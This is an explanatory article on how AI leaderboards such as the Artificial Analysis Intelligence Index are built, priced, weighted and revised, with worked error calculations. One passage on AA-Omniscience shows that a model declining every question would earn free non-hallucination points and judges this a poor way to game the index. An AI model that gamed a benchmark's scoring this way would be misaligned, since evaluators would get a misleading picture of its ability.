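# AI model leaderboards, intelligence indices and cost per task: how they are built and how they can mislead

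## How language models are tested, priced and ranked

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text. Several hundred are now on sale or free to download, and a few organisations test them and publish rankings called leaderboards. The tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answers. Some organisations also combine a model's results on several benchmarks into one number, called an index, and plot it against the cost of using the model.

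As of September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, at 53 on its Intelligence Index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. An average test task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable, 2.3 times as much. Astra looks like the obvious purchase, but a buyer may learn less from these figures than it seems.

On one set of tests, with each model at its highest setting, Astra and Fable had average scores less than a point apart, but Fable cost more than twice as much to run at published prices. The two models also have different strengths. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model carries out tasks at a computer's command line, Astra scored 59% and Fable 52%. On the separate score that Artificial Analysis publishes for medicine and health, Fable scored 58 and Astra 52. These results give a software firm little reason to pay more for Fable,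 though a hospital might have one.

### From prompt to score

Following one question from CritPt v2, a benchmark of research-level physics problems that counts towards the current version of the index, shows where a score comes from.

The evaluator first picks a model and a reasoning effort, the setting (low, high, max and so on) that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Effort changes results so much that one model is in practice several entries on a leaderboard. These are the September index scores of the buyer's two candidates:

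| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 46 | 47 |
| Medium | 50 | 49 |
| High | 51 | 51 |
| Extra high | 52 | 53 |
| Max | 53 | 53 |

At low effort, Astra cost $0.82 per task and Fable $2.37, so Astra's cost quadrupled for its last seven points. The gap between effort levels can be much wider. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max effort, which cost ten times as much.

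The question then goes to the model through a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and passes results back to it. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, with a Python workspace cut off from the internet. The model writes code, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model continues until it submits an answer. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of longer tasks that simulate office projects, allows up to 500 turns per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The model must end by calling a "finish" tool with a list of the files it made, and the graders ignore any file that isn't on the list.

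An attempt is one run through a task. Anthropic's engineering advice on testing AI agents is to make several attempts at each task, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. On CritPt, a model makes five attempts at each of the 40 questions.

A program, a person or another AI model then decides whether each answer is correct. CritPt answers are numbers, formulas or short Python functions, so the benchmark's official grading server can check them automatically. Other tests need more judgement. On HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question exam, a language model decides whether each answer matches the key. AA-Briefcase draws its AI judges from panels of three models, each from a different company, to reduce bias towards related models.

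Models can lose points for reasons that have little to do with their ability. The research organisation Epoch AI found that one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, got 15% on the multiple-choice science test GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing would get 25%. The model had often failed to put its answer in the required format, and the grader gave those answers no points. Anthropic's engineers describe another model that failed a test as written because it had found a better solution for the user than the test allowed for.

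The last step is to divide the number of successes by the number of attempts, which gives the pass rate. GPT-6 Astra, at high effort, succeeded in 144 of 200 attempts on these CritPt questions, a pass rate of 72%. A question that the model solves three times out of five adds three successes, so the pass rate measures how reliably the model answers such questions correctly on a single try. The share of questions it could solve at least once may be much higher.

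### What a task costs

Providers charge for each token a model reads or writes. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one. Each provider publishes a list price per million tokens, with separate rates for input (what the harness sends to the model), cached input, and output (what the model writes, including its reasoning). In September 2026, the list price of GPT-6 Astra was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

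Providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have already processed in an earlier call. A model retains nothing between calls, so the harness usually has to resend the history on every turn: the instructions, the files, and each command so far with its result. Most of that text is cached input. For Astra the discount was 90%, which brought the price to $1 per million tokens.

Suppose a task uses 50,000 tokens of fresh input, 400,000 of cached input and 20,000 of output. At Astra's prices the bill is:

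- fresh input: 50,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.50
- cached input: 400,000 × $1 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.40
- output: 20,000 × $50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.00

That makes $1.90. Without the cache discount it would be $5.50. (OpenAI also added 25% for text that its servers stored in the cache for the first time, which the example leaves out.)

The token counts are invented, but the imbalance between input and output is real and, if anything, understated. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model processed 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens on the tests in the current index, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1.

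Cost per task is the average of such bills over all attempts, including failed ones. It can differ widely between models with similar list prices, because some models write far more than others. In the September comparison, Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. Each developer also has its own way of splitting text into tokens, and list prices generally refer to the developer's own tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*. The same page of text can therefore contain more billable tokens with one model than with another.

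### Elo ratings and the Pareto frontier

Pass rates need answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. For a chat reply or the design of a 3D scene there may be no such thing, so evaluators put two models' outputs side by side and have a judge choose the better one. An Elo rating, an idea borrowed from chess, turns many of these choices into one score per model. The evaluator fits the ratings so that the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. On the conventional scale, if A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B):

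expected share of wins for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

AA-3D is a benchmark on which people judge interactive 3D scenes that models have built. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra leads it with 1318, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 1271. If AA-3D follows the conventional scale, on which a 400-point gap means ten wins for every loss, Astra's 47-point lead means it should win about 57 of every 100 comparisons with Fable (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−47 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.57). That is a smaller lead than the scores might suggest to readers who don't know the scale.

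Only the differences between ratings on the same leaderboard are meaningful, because the starting point is arbitrary. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 on the AA-Briefcase benchmark, but sets a different model to 1600 on GDPval-AA. A rating of 1300 on one therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1300 on the other.

The second tool, the Pareto frontier, helps readers interpret charts of score against cost. In a hypothetical chart, model A scores 60 and costs $5 per task, model B scores 50 and costs $1, and model C scores 48 and costs $2. Nobody who trusts the chart should choose C, since B scores higher and costs less. Choosing between A and B means deciding whether ten more points are worth four more dollars per task. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without being worse on the other. Artificial Analysis'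 *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) describes models on the frontier as those with no cheaper alternative at a given level of intelligence.

By that rule, Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort would drop off the frontier in the buyer's comparison, because Astra matched its score at a lower cost. But the published scores are whole numbers. If Fable's unrounded score was a few tenths higher than Astra's, it could stay on the frontier, though the buyer would pay a lot for that small difference.

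### Where the scores come from

Most scores that buyers see come from one of four kinds of source. The first to appear is usually the developer's own launch table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement included scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI agents adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. Developers know their models well and can test them before anyone else has access, but they also choose which benchmarks, settings and rival models to show.

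Independent testers don't always get the scores that AI companies report. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in settings and adds that those who report scores often leave out the prompt and other details that would explain the difference. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better coding. Artificial Analysis then ran both models on its separate Coding Agent Index, using OpenAI's own coding harness, and found that Astra was level with its predecessor and Sol was three points below its own. The two companies may have measured different kinds of coding.

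Artificial Analysis belongs to the second kind of source, independent evaluators that run the tests themselves. It is a private company that publishes index scores, prices and speeds for hundreds of models, along with its methods. It is independent in that it tests models it did not build, but it still works with their makers, and in November 2026 it launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs the ARC-AGI tests and plots scores against cost per task because it considers efficient problem-solving part of intelligence. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a line joins one model's results at several reasoning levels, so readers can see how score and cost change with more reasoning. The chart leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run.

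Epoch AI, a non-profit funded mainly by grants and donations, runs some benchmarks itself and also collects results from others, partly because some tests would cost too much to repeat. For most of its own runs, it publishes the full logs, including each answer and how the grader scored it. It knows less about the results it collects and, where it can, relies on the benchmarks' creators to check them. Readers of its database should therefore check whether a given score comes from Epoch AI's own run or from another source.

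Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor picks the better reply before the site reveals their names. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names appear don't count. The site originally used Elo ratings but now uses the closely related Bradley–Terry model, a change its founders announced in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Classic Elo adjusts ratings after every contest, so the order of the votes affects the result, while Bradley–Terry fits all the ratings together from all the votes. The company publishes its leaderboards, some of its voting data and, in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code that calculates the rankings. It earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, including AI developers whose models it ranks. The votes show which replies people liked on the requests they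 chose to make, but not whether those replies were true, which many voters probably couldn't easily check.

### Why people want one number

On 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The index combines nine benchmarks, and when version 5 came out in October, six different models led at least one of them. Much of the appeal of an index is that it gives buyers a single ranking to use when different models lead different benchmarks.

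A single number also makes the cost chart possible. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) used that chart to argue that a cheap DeepSeek model might offer the most intelligence for the money. Making that judgement would take longer with a separate chart for every test. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limits and may not fit every use, but still calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric".

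An index score needs its version and date. GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored 61 on version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*), then 53 in the comparison of 9 September and 57 on version 5 in October. Its cost per task rose from $1.67 to $3.26 and then to $6.24. The tests changed between these results, so a buyer who compared the 61 with another model's 58 from a later version would be comparing scores from different tests.

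## How a weighted-average index is calculated, and how precise it is

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index by multiplying each benchmark score by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Anyone who has the scores can repeat the calculation. A lead of one or two points is hard to interpret, because part of it may come from the choice of test questions, the grading or chance.

### The nine benchmarks and the formula

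Version 5.0.1, the current one in November 2026, has nine benchmarks in four categories. Each category gets a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces files for simulated office projects | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across business apps | 5% | 657 | 1 |
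| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions on long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of real open-source projects | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works at a computer's command line | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out scientific research tasks at a command line | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 | 5 |
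| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions or declines to | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Sits an expert-level exam | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

AA-Omniscience supplies two separate scores. Accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, has a weight of 10%. The other 5% goes to the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the rate at which the model gives wrong answers when it could have declined. That makes ten terms in the formula:

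Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀)

Each s is a score between 0 and 1, each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For an invented model, the sum looks like this:

| Term | Score | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (Elo 1500) | 0.50 | 15% | 7.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 0.70 | 5% | 3.5 |
| GDP.pdf | 0.20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 0.40 | 15% | 6.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.50 | 10% | 5.0 |
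| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.40 | 15% | 6.0 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 0.60 | 10% | 6.0 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 0.50 | 10% | 5.0 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 0.60 | 5% | 3.0 |
| HLE-Diamond | 0.60 | 10% | 6.0 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **49.0** |

### Putting different kinds of score on one scale

Nine of the ten terms are already percentages, but they are calculated under very different rules. A Terminal-Bench task counts only if the model's work passes every test. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective the model completes, but no credit if the model breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. FrontierCode also gives partial credit, unless the attempt fails a check that would stop a project's maintainer from accepting the change.

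GDP.pdf has the strictest scoring rule, because an attempt passes only if it meets all of a task's criteria. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, or about 13 each. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 26% of attempts. In October the best score on GDP.pdf was 33% and the best on AutomationBench-AA was 78%, according to Artificial Analysis. The scoring rules probably explain some of that difference, so the gap is weak evidence that models are worse at reading documents than at running workflows.

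AA-Briefcase needs a conversion, because its result is an Elo rating. AI judges compare two models' files for the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Other checks are pass-or-fail items on a rubric, a list of requirements for the task. Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into synthetic head-to-head matches and combines everything into one rating, using a relative of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. The rating then becomes a score:

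AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.05 to the score and 0.75 points to the index (0.05 × 15). On the conventional Elo scale, a model that gains 100 points on an evenly matched opponent then wins 64 of every 100 comparisons with it. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which anchors the scale at 1000, gets 3.75 of the 15 available points. A model rated 1812, the highest published rating in October, gets 9.8.

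The evaluator chose the numbers 500 and 2000. There is no natural choice, because an Elo rating has no maximum to treat as a perfect score. Dividing by 1500 instead would make the same 100 Elo points worth a full index point, without changing how often any model wins. Artificial Analysis keeps the range fixed so that a given rating always contributes the same amount, but may update it as models improve.

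It also freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. Elo ratings come from a joint fit to all the comparisons, so without the freeze, adding a competitor's model could lower an existing model's index score. However, the index may then use a different rating from the one on the AA-Briefcase leaderboard. Sebastian Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher who lists index scores in an online gallery of model designs, gives this as one reason why the published components don't always add up to the official total. He copies the total from the evaluator's site instead of trying to reconstruct it. Freezing a rating also preserves any effect of luck from the model's single attempt at each task.

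### Points for declining to answer

A model that declined to answer any of the 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions would have an accuracy of zero but still earn all 5 index points for non-hallucination. It would give no wrong answers, so its hallucination rate would be zero and its non-hallucination rate 100%.

The methodology page doesn't specify the denominator of the hallucination rate. For the model that always declines, the rate is zero whether the denominator is all questions or only those the model didn't answer correctly. (As a share of attempted answers, it would be zero divided by zero.) For other models, the choice of denominator affects the score. If a model gets 50% right, gets 20% wrong and declines 30%, its hallucination rate is 20% of all questions but 40% of those it didn't get right, so it would earn 4 points under the first definition and 3 under the second.

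The definition also affects how likely a model must be to answer correctly before guessing improves its expected score. If the rate is a share of all questions, a right answer gains twice as much as a wrong one loses, so a model should guess whenever its chance of being right is above one in three. If the rate is a share of the questions not answered correctly, the model in the example should guess only when its chance is above about 63%. AA-Omniscience's headline score, which Artificial Analysis publishes separately, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals. On that score, the threshold is 50%, and the model that always declines gets zero.

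Declining every question is a poor way to game the index, because a good model would lose more in accuracy than it gained. The free 5 points matter more near the bottom of the table, where a cautious weak model can outscore a slightly more knowledgeable one that guesses.

### What a point means

The improvement needed to gain one index point varies widely between benchmarks. A model gains a point by solving four more CritPt problems on every attempt, or by answering 100 more HLE-Diamond questions correctly. On AA-Omniscience it takes 300 more correct answers if the hallucination rate stays the same, and on AA-Briefcase it takes 133 more Elo points. Some points depend on whether a model can accept images, not on how well it reasons. HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images, and models that can't accept images get only the text but are still graded on all 1,000 questions. This can lower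 their index by up to 2.7 points.

Two benchmarks with equal weights can have unequal influence on the ranking, because a benchmark's influence also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15% of the index. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 42% on FrontierCode and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, a difference worth 2.1 index points. On Terminal-Bench-Science they scored 63% and 13%, a difference worth 7.5 points.

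Strengths and weaknesses can offset each other in an average, as they did for Astra and Fable in September. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, both at max effort. Opus was four percentage points ahead on FrontierCode (46% to 42%) and four behind on Terminal-Bench-Science (59% to 63%). The two benchmarks have the same weight, so these differences, worth 0.6 index points each, cancelled out. On HLE-Diamond, the models tied at 78% on the reasoning questions, but Opus got 58% of the knowledge questions right and Astra got 50%.

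Category scores show some of the variation that the total leaves out. Raschka calculates them for the models in his gallery. For Mistral Large 4 in early November, he got 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, while the official total was 26.0. The model scored about three times as high on knowledge work as on science, though this comparison is rough because the scoring rules differ.

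### Repeat error

Running the same questions again usually changes a model's score a little. This is repeat error, and more attempts reduce it.

For version 4.2 of the index, published in September 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, presumably meaning one index point. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The estimate came from experiments on certain models with more than ten repeats of every benchmark in the index. It therefore indicates only how far the score might move if the company ran the same tests again.

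The estimate may not carry over to version 5.0.1, whose methodology page gives no interval for the index. The new version places half its weight on four small benchmarks (CritPt, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode), which together have 308 tasks, about 6% of the index's total. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of those tasks on every attempt, variation between repeated runs of these four benchmarks alone would give a 95% interval of about ±1.6 index points. Real models are more consistent, because they nearly always solve some tasks and never solve others. If the model had a 50% chance on only 40% of the tasks and always solved or always failed the rest, the interval would be about ±1.0. The old estimate could therefore still be roughly right, but only for models that are fairly consistent.

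Extra attempts can make a score more precise. Artificial Analysis' smaller *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) checks whether companies that host a model for others preserve its accuracy. One of its three tests asks 25 questions about long documents. In November, Artificial Analysis raised the number of attempts per question from 10 to 25, corrected two answer keys and updated the grader. The average 95% interval on that test narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The extra attempts alone should multiply repeat error by √(10 ÷ 25), or 0.63, which would give ±3.0, so the better grading may have contributed too.

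Those intervals look very narrow for a 25-question test. They are suitable here because the evaluator is comparing copies of the same model on the same 25 questions, but they would be much too narrow for a claim about how well the model handles long documents in general.

### Sampling error

The 40 physics problems in CritPt's hard subset are a sample of all the problems of that kind that could have been written. A model would get a different score on a different 40, even if it answered each problem the same way every time. This is sampling error, and repeating the same questions does not reduce it.

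For a benchmark with n tasks and k attempts at each, both errors fit into one formula:

variance of the score = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k)

B measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and W measures how much the result varies between attempts at the same task. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. More attempts per task shrink only the second term. At a pass rate of 50%, B and W add up to 0.25, and the standard error is largest when W is zero, which happens when the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. The standard error is then 0.5 ÷ √n.

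| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error at a 50% pass rate | Weight | Standard error in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 7.9 percentage points | 10% | 0.79 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 | 10% | 0.62 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 6.0 | 15% | 0.90 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 4.4 | 15% | 0.65 |

Independent errors partly offset each other, so the combined standard error is √(0.79² + 0.62² + 0.90² + 0.65²), or about 1.5 index points. The 95% interval is roughly twice that on each side, or ±2.9 points. This is an upper limit for the four benchmarks, but the leading models' scores on them are close enough to 50% that the real figure probably isn't much lower. The larger question sets add little, with HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions contributing at most 0.16 points of standard error and AA-Omniscience's 3,000 contributing less.

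AA-Briefcase is missing from the table because its error is harder to work out. Its 91 tasks belong to only four scenarios, and tasks within a scenario share files and a business problem, so a model that happens to do well on one scenario gains on many tasks at once. For predicting how a model would do on a fifth scenario, the effective sample size may be closer to 4 than to 91. AA-Briefcase carries as much weight as any other benchmark in the index.

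The formula estimates how much a score would vary if the tasks were redrawn at random from a pool of similar ones. The actual tasks weren't drawn at random. Experts chose them, and for CritPt's hard subset the evaluator left out the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Sampling error still matters to a buyer, who cares about tasks that aren't on the test, though someone who cares only about these particular tasks can ignore it.

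Other evaluators' intervals may include different sources of error, so error bars from different sites aren't always comparable. Epoch AI's intervals extend one standard error on each side, which covers the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Its GPQA Diamond score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the margin of 3 points, is based on 3,168 answers (16 runs of 198 questions). Variation between repeat runs alone could give a standard error of at most 0.9 points, so the rest of the uncertainty must come from the choice of questions. An evaluator that left out the uncertainty from question choice could publish a much narrower interval from the same answers.

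### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Most readers want to know which of two models is better. Sampling error affects that comparison less than it affects each model's score, because all the models are tested on the same tasks. If the 40 physics problems happen to be unusually hard, both models lose points and the difference between them changes little.

Suppose, for simplicity, that two invented models each either always or never solve a given CritPt problem. Of 40 problems, both models solve 15, both fail 15, model A alone solves seven, and model B alone solves three. A scores 55% (22 of 40) and B scores 45% (18 of 40). If they had taken separate tests of 40 problems each, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be 11.1 percentage points. On a shared test, only the ten problems on which they differ add to the uncertainty, and the standard error drops to 7.7 points. The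 difference is still too small to show that A is better at physics, but the evidence is stronger than the separate scores suggest.

This helps more when the two models are more similar. If each has a standard error of 1.5 index points and r is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2 × (1 − r)). That is 2.1 points when r is 0, 1.5 when r is 0.5, and 0.9 when r is 0.8. Calculating r requires each model's result on every task, which a published total doesn't provide.

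In the October results, Claude Opus 5.5 (58) leads Gemini 4 Argon (50) by too much for sampling error on the four small benchmarks to explain, whatever the correlation r. Its one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to mean anything on its own. Its three-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol (55) just meets the usual 95% standard if r is 0.5, but falls well short if r is zero. Halving these errors would take four times as many tasks, and experts have to review every task for benchmarks like Terminal-Bench-Science.

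### When the grader changes

Neither kind of error includes grading mistakes. If a grader rejects a correct answer because of its wording, it may well do so on every repeat, and averaging the repeats will not correct the score.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI graders on three benchmarks with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as part of version 4.1.1 of the index. Most models' totals moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. But Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, at extra-high effort, rose by 2.7 points without any change to the model. Some of that increase may have come from a new version of a customer-service benchmark, introduced in the same update, which corrected that benchmark's own grading. The increase was well outside the ±1 interval that the company gave for the next version of the index, so the interval apparently doesn't cover changes to graders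 and benchmarks.

Answer keys and time limits can be wrong too. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology page, one revision of AA-LCR, a test on long documents that has since left the index, corrected 16 answer keys on a test of 100 questions. At the 5% weight used in version 4.2, that many wrong keys could lower a model's index score by up to 0.8 points. On SciCode, a scientific coding test, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for running a model's code from 60 seconds to 300 after slow but correct programs had been counted as failures. Version 5.0.1 exists because CritPt improved its grading and Artificial Analysis regraded every model. Publishing these corrections is a good sign about Artificial Analysis, but the corrections also mean that some earlier scores were off by amounts that no error bar included.

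### AI judges from the companies being ranked

Programs alone grade four of the nine benchmarks, which together carry 40% of the weight. Language models wholly or partly grade the other five, and all of those judges come from companies whose models are in the ranking. For FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, which together make up 45% of the index, the AI judge is a single OpenAI model. FrontierCode also uses ordinary software tests. A judge might prefer answers that resemble its own.

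On AA-Briefcase, where the judgements are most subjective, the three judges on each panel come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis picks one of them for each comparison and balances the picks overall, so each verdict comes from a single model rather than a vote. On the rubric, the same judge always handles a given check, so even a strict judge is equally strict with every model.

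To see how much such a panel can help, suppose each judge picks its own company's model in 55% of comparisons that should be even. With an OpenAI model as the only judge, OpenAI's models would gain about 35 Elo points, or 0.26 index points, against an equally good model from DeepSeek. With the panel, the OpenAI judge handles only a third of the comparisons, so the advantage falls to about 12 Elo points, or 0.09 index points. When OpenAI's models are compared with Anthropic's, the two judges' biases would cancel out. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no judge on the panel, would still be at a slight disadvantage against models from the three companies that do.

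There is little evidence on whether the judges are actually biased. Artificial Analysis checked whether judges favoured their own model families on a separate legal benchmark, where all three judges on the panel grade every item. It reports that the favouritism was minimal, but its methodology page gives no figures.

The panel also covers only 15% of the index. If lenient grading by the OpenAI judges added one percentage point to OpenAI's scores on the four benchmarks they grade, OpenAI's index score would rise by 0.45 points, more than it would from the much cruder bias in the AA-Briefcase example. There is less room for favouritism on HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, where the judge checks answers against a key, and on GDP.pdf the judge isn't told which model wrote the answer. Artificial Analysis chose its answer-checking model because it agreed well with human graders. This suggests the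 model is accurate overall, but its few mistakes could still favour one company.

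## How the choice of tests and weights changes the ranking

Between 3 and 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three versions of the Intelligence Index. Astra was level with Sol on the first, four points ahead on the second and six points ahead on the third. The gap changed because the index had new tests and new weights each time.

### Three versions in a week

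OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, when version 4.1.1 of the index was current. Astra scored 61, the same as Sol. The evaluator's summary, which Willison quoted that day, put it five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. The result was odd because OpenAI's president was calling Astra a generational leap. *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* ("OpenAI's latest AI, Astra, is fifth?"; Seo Hyo-bin, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, covers the argument that followed about whether the index still reflected real performance.

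The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now second, four points ahead of Sol. Version 4.3 followed within days, and the announcement listed Fable 5.1 and Astra at 53, Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 and Sol at 47. All the totals had fallen because the new tests were harder, but Sol had lost 14 points and Fable 5.1 had lost 13, while Astra had lost only eight. Astra had previously been behind Muse Spark 1.3 and was now five points ahead of it.

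Version 4.1.1 used the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) had published in June for version 4.1. Here they are beside the September weights:

| Test | What it covers | v4.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Work from 44 occupations | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase | Simulated office projects | – | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service | 14% | 5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | – | – | 5% |
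| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 16% | 10% | 10% (new edition) |
| SciCode | Scientific coding | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level exam | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science | 6% | – | – |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-LCR | Questions on long documents | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Professional documents | – | 10% | 10% |
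| AA-Omniscience accuracy | Factual questions | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | Declining instead of guessing | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Only about half of the index's weight stayed on the same tests between version 4.1 and version 4.3, if the new edition of Terminal-Bench counts as a new test.

### Where Astra's six points came from

The results that Artificial Analysis published for Astra and Sol on 9 September are enough to reconstruct most of the six-point gap between them on version 4.3. The table multiplies the difference in score on each test by that test's weight, on the assumption that AA-Briefcase's current conversion applies to both Elo-rated tests.

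| Component | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hallucination rate | 8% | 49% | 5% | +2.05 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 40% | 59% | 10% | +1.90 |
| AA-Briefcase | – | about 90 Elo higher | 15% | +0.68 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 60% | 69% | 5% | +0.45 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | – | 4 points higher | 10% | +0.40 |
| GDP.pdf | 27% | 31% | 10% | +0.40 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | – | about 45 Elo lower | 10% | −0.23 |
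| **Total** | | | **65%** | **+5.65** |

Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, SciCode and AA-LCR make up the other 35% of the weight. The published totals are rounded to whole numbers, so Astra's true lead over Sol could be anywhere from five to seven points. Those four tests therefore contributed between −0.65 and +1.35 points to that lead, so Astra can't have been much better than Sol on them overall.

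The biggest contribution came from giving fewer wrong answers. Sol's hallucination rate was 92% and Astra's was 51%. When Sol didn't know an answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one, while Astra did so about half the time. This reading assumes that the rate is a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The evaluator's methodology page doesn't specify the denominator, but older results rule out a share of all questions. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that a Google model had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to more than 100%.

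That improvement would have added 2.6 points in the January version, where the non-hallucination rate had a weight of 6.25%, 1.6 points in June (4%) and 2.1 points in September (5%).

On version 4.1.1, Astra's better results on AA-Omniscience should have put it about two points ahead of Sol. They tied, so Astra must have lost about two points to Sol on other tests. It lost roughly half a point on GDPval-AA, then the most heavily weighted test, and must have lost the rest on the other older tests.

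The two tests added in version 4.2 account for only about 1.1 points of Astra's four-point lead. Giving more weight to AA-Omniscience and less to GDPval-AA added another 0.7. The remaining two points or so must have come from changes to the weights or grading of the other old tests. For example, the customer-service test's weight fell from 14% to 5%, and Terminal-Bench's fell from 16% to 10%. The changes to the old tests probably helped Astra more than the new tests did, though the announcement focused mostly on the new ones.

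### Did the evaluator change the index to fit the result?

It looks bad when an evaluator changes its index the day after an awkward result. If it revises the index only when a ranking seems wrong, the rankings will drift towards what people already believed and be worth less as independent evidence. This can happen even if the evaluator is honest and has no wish to help a particular company.

OpenAI had featured Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench in its launch charts, and versions of both entered the index within a week. Companies tend to feature tests on which their models do well, so adding these two was likely to help Astra. But both tests suited an index that was moving towards longer, more practical tasks, and their addition isn't evidence of an intent to favour OpenAI.

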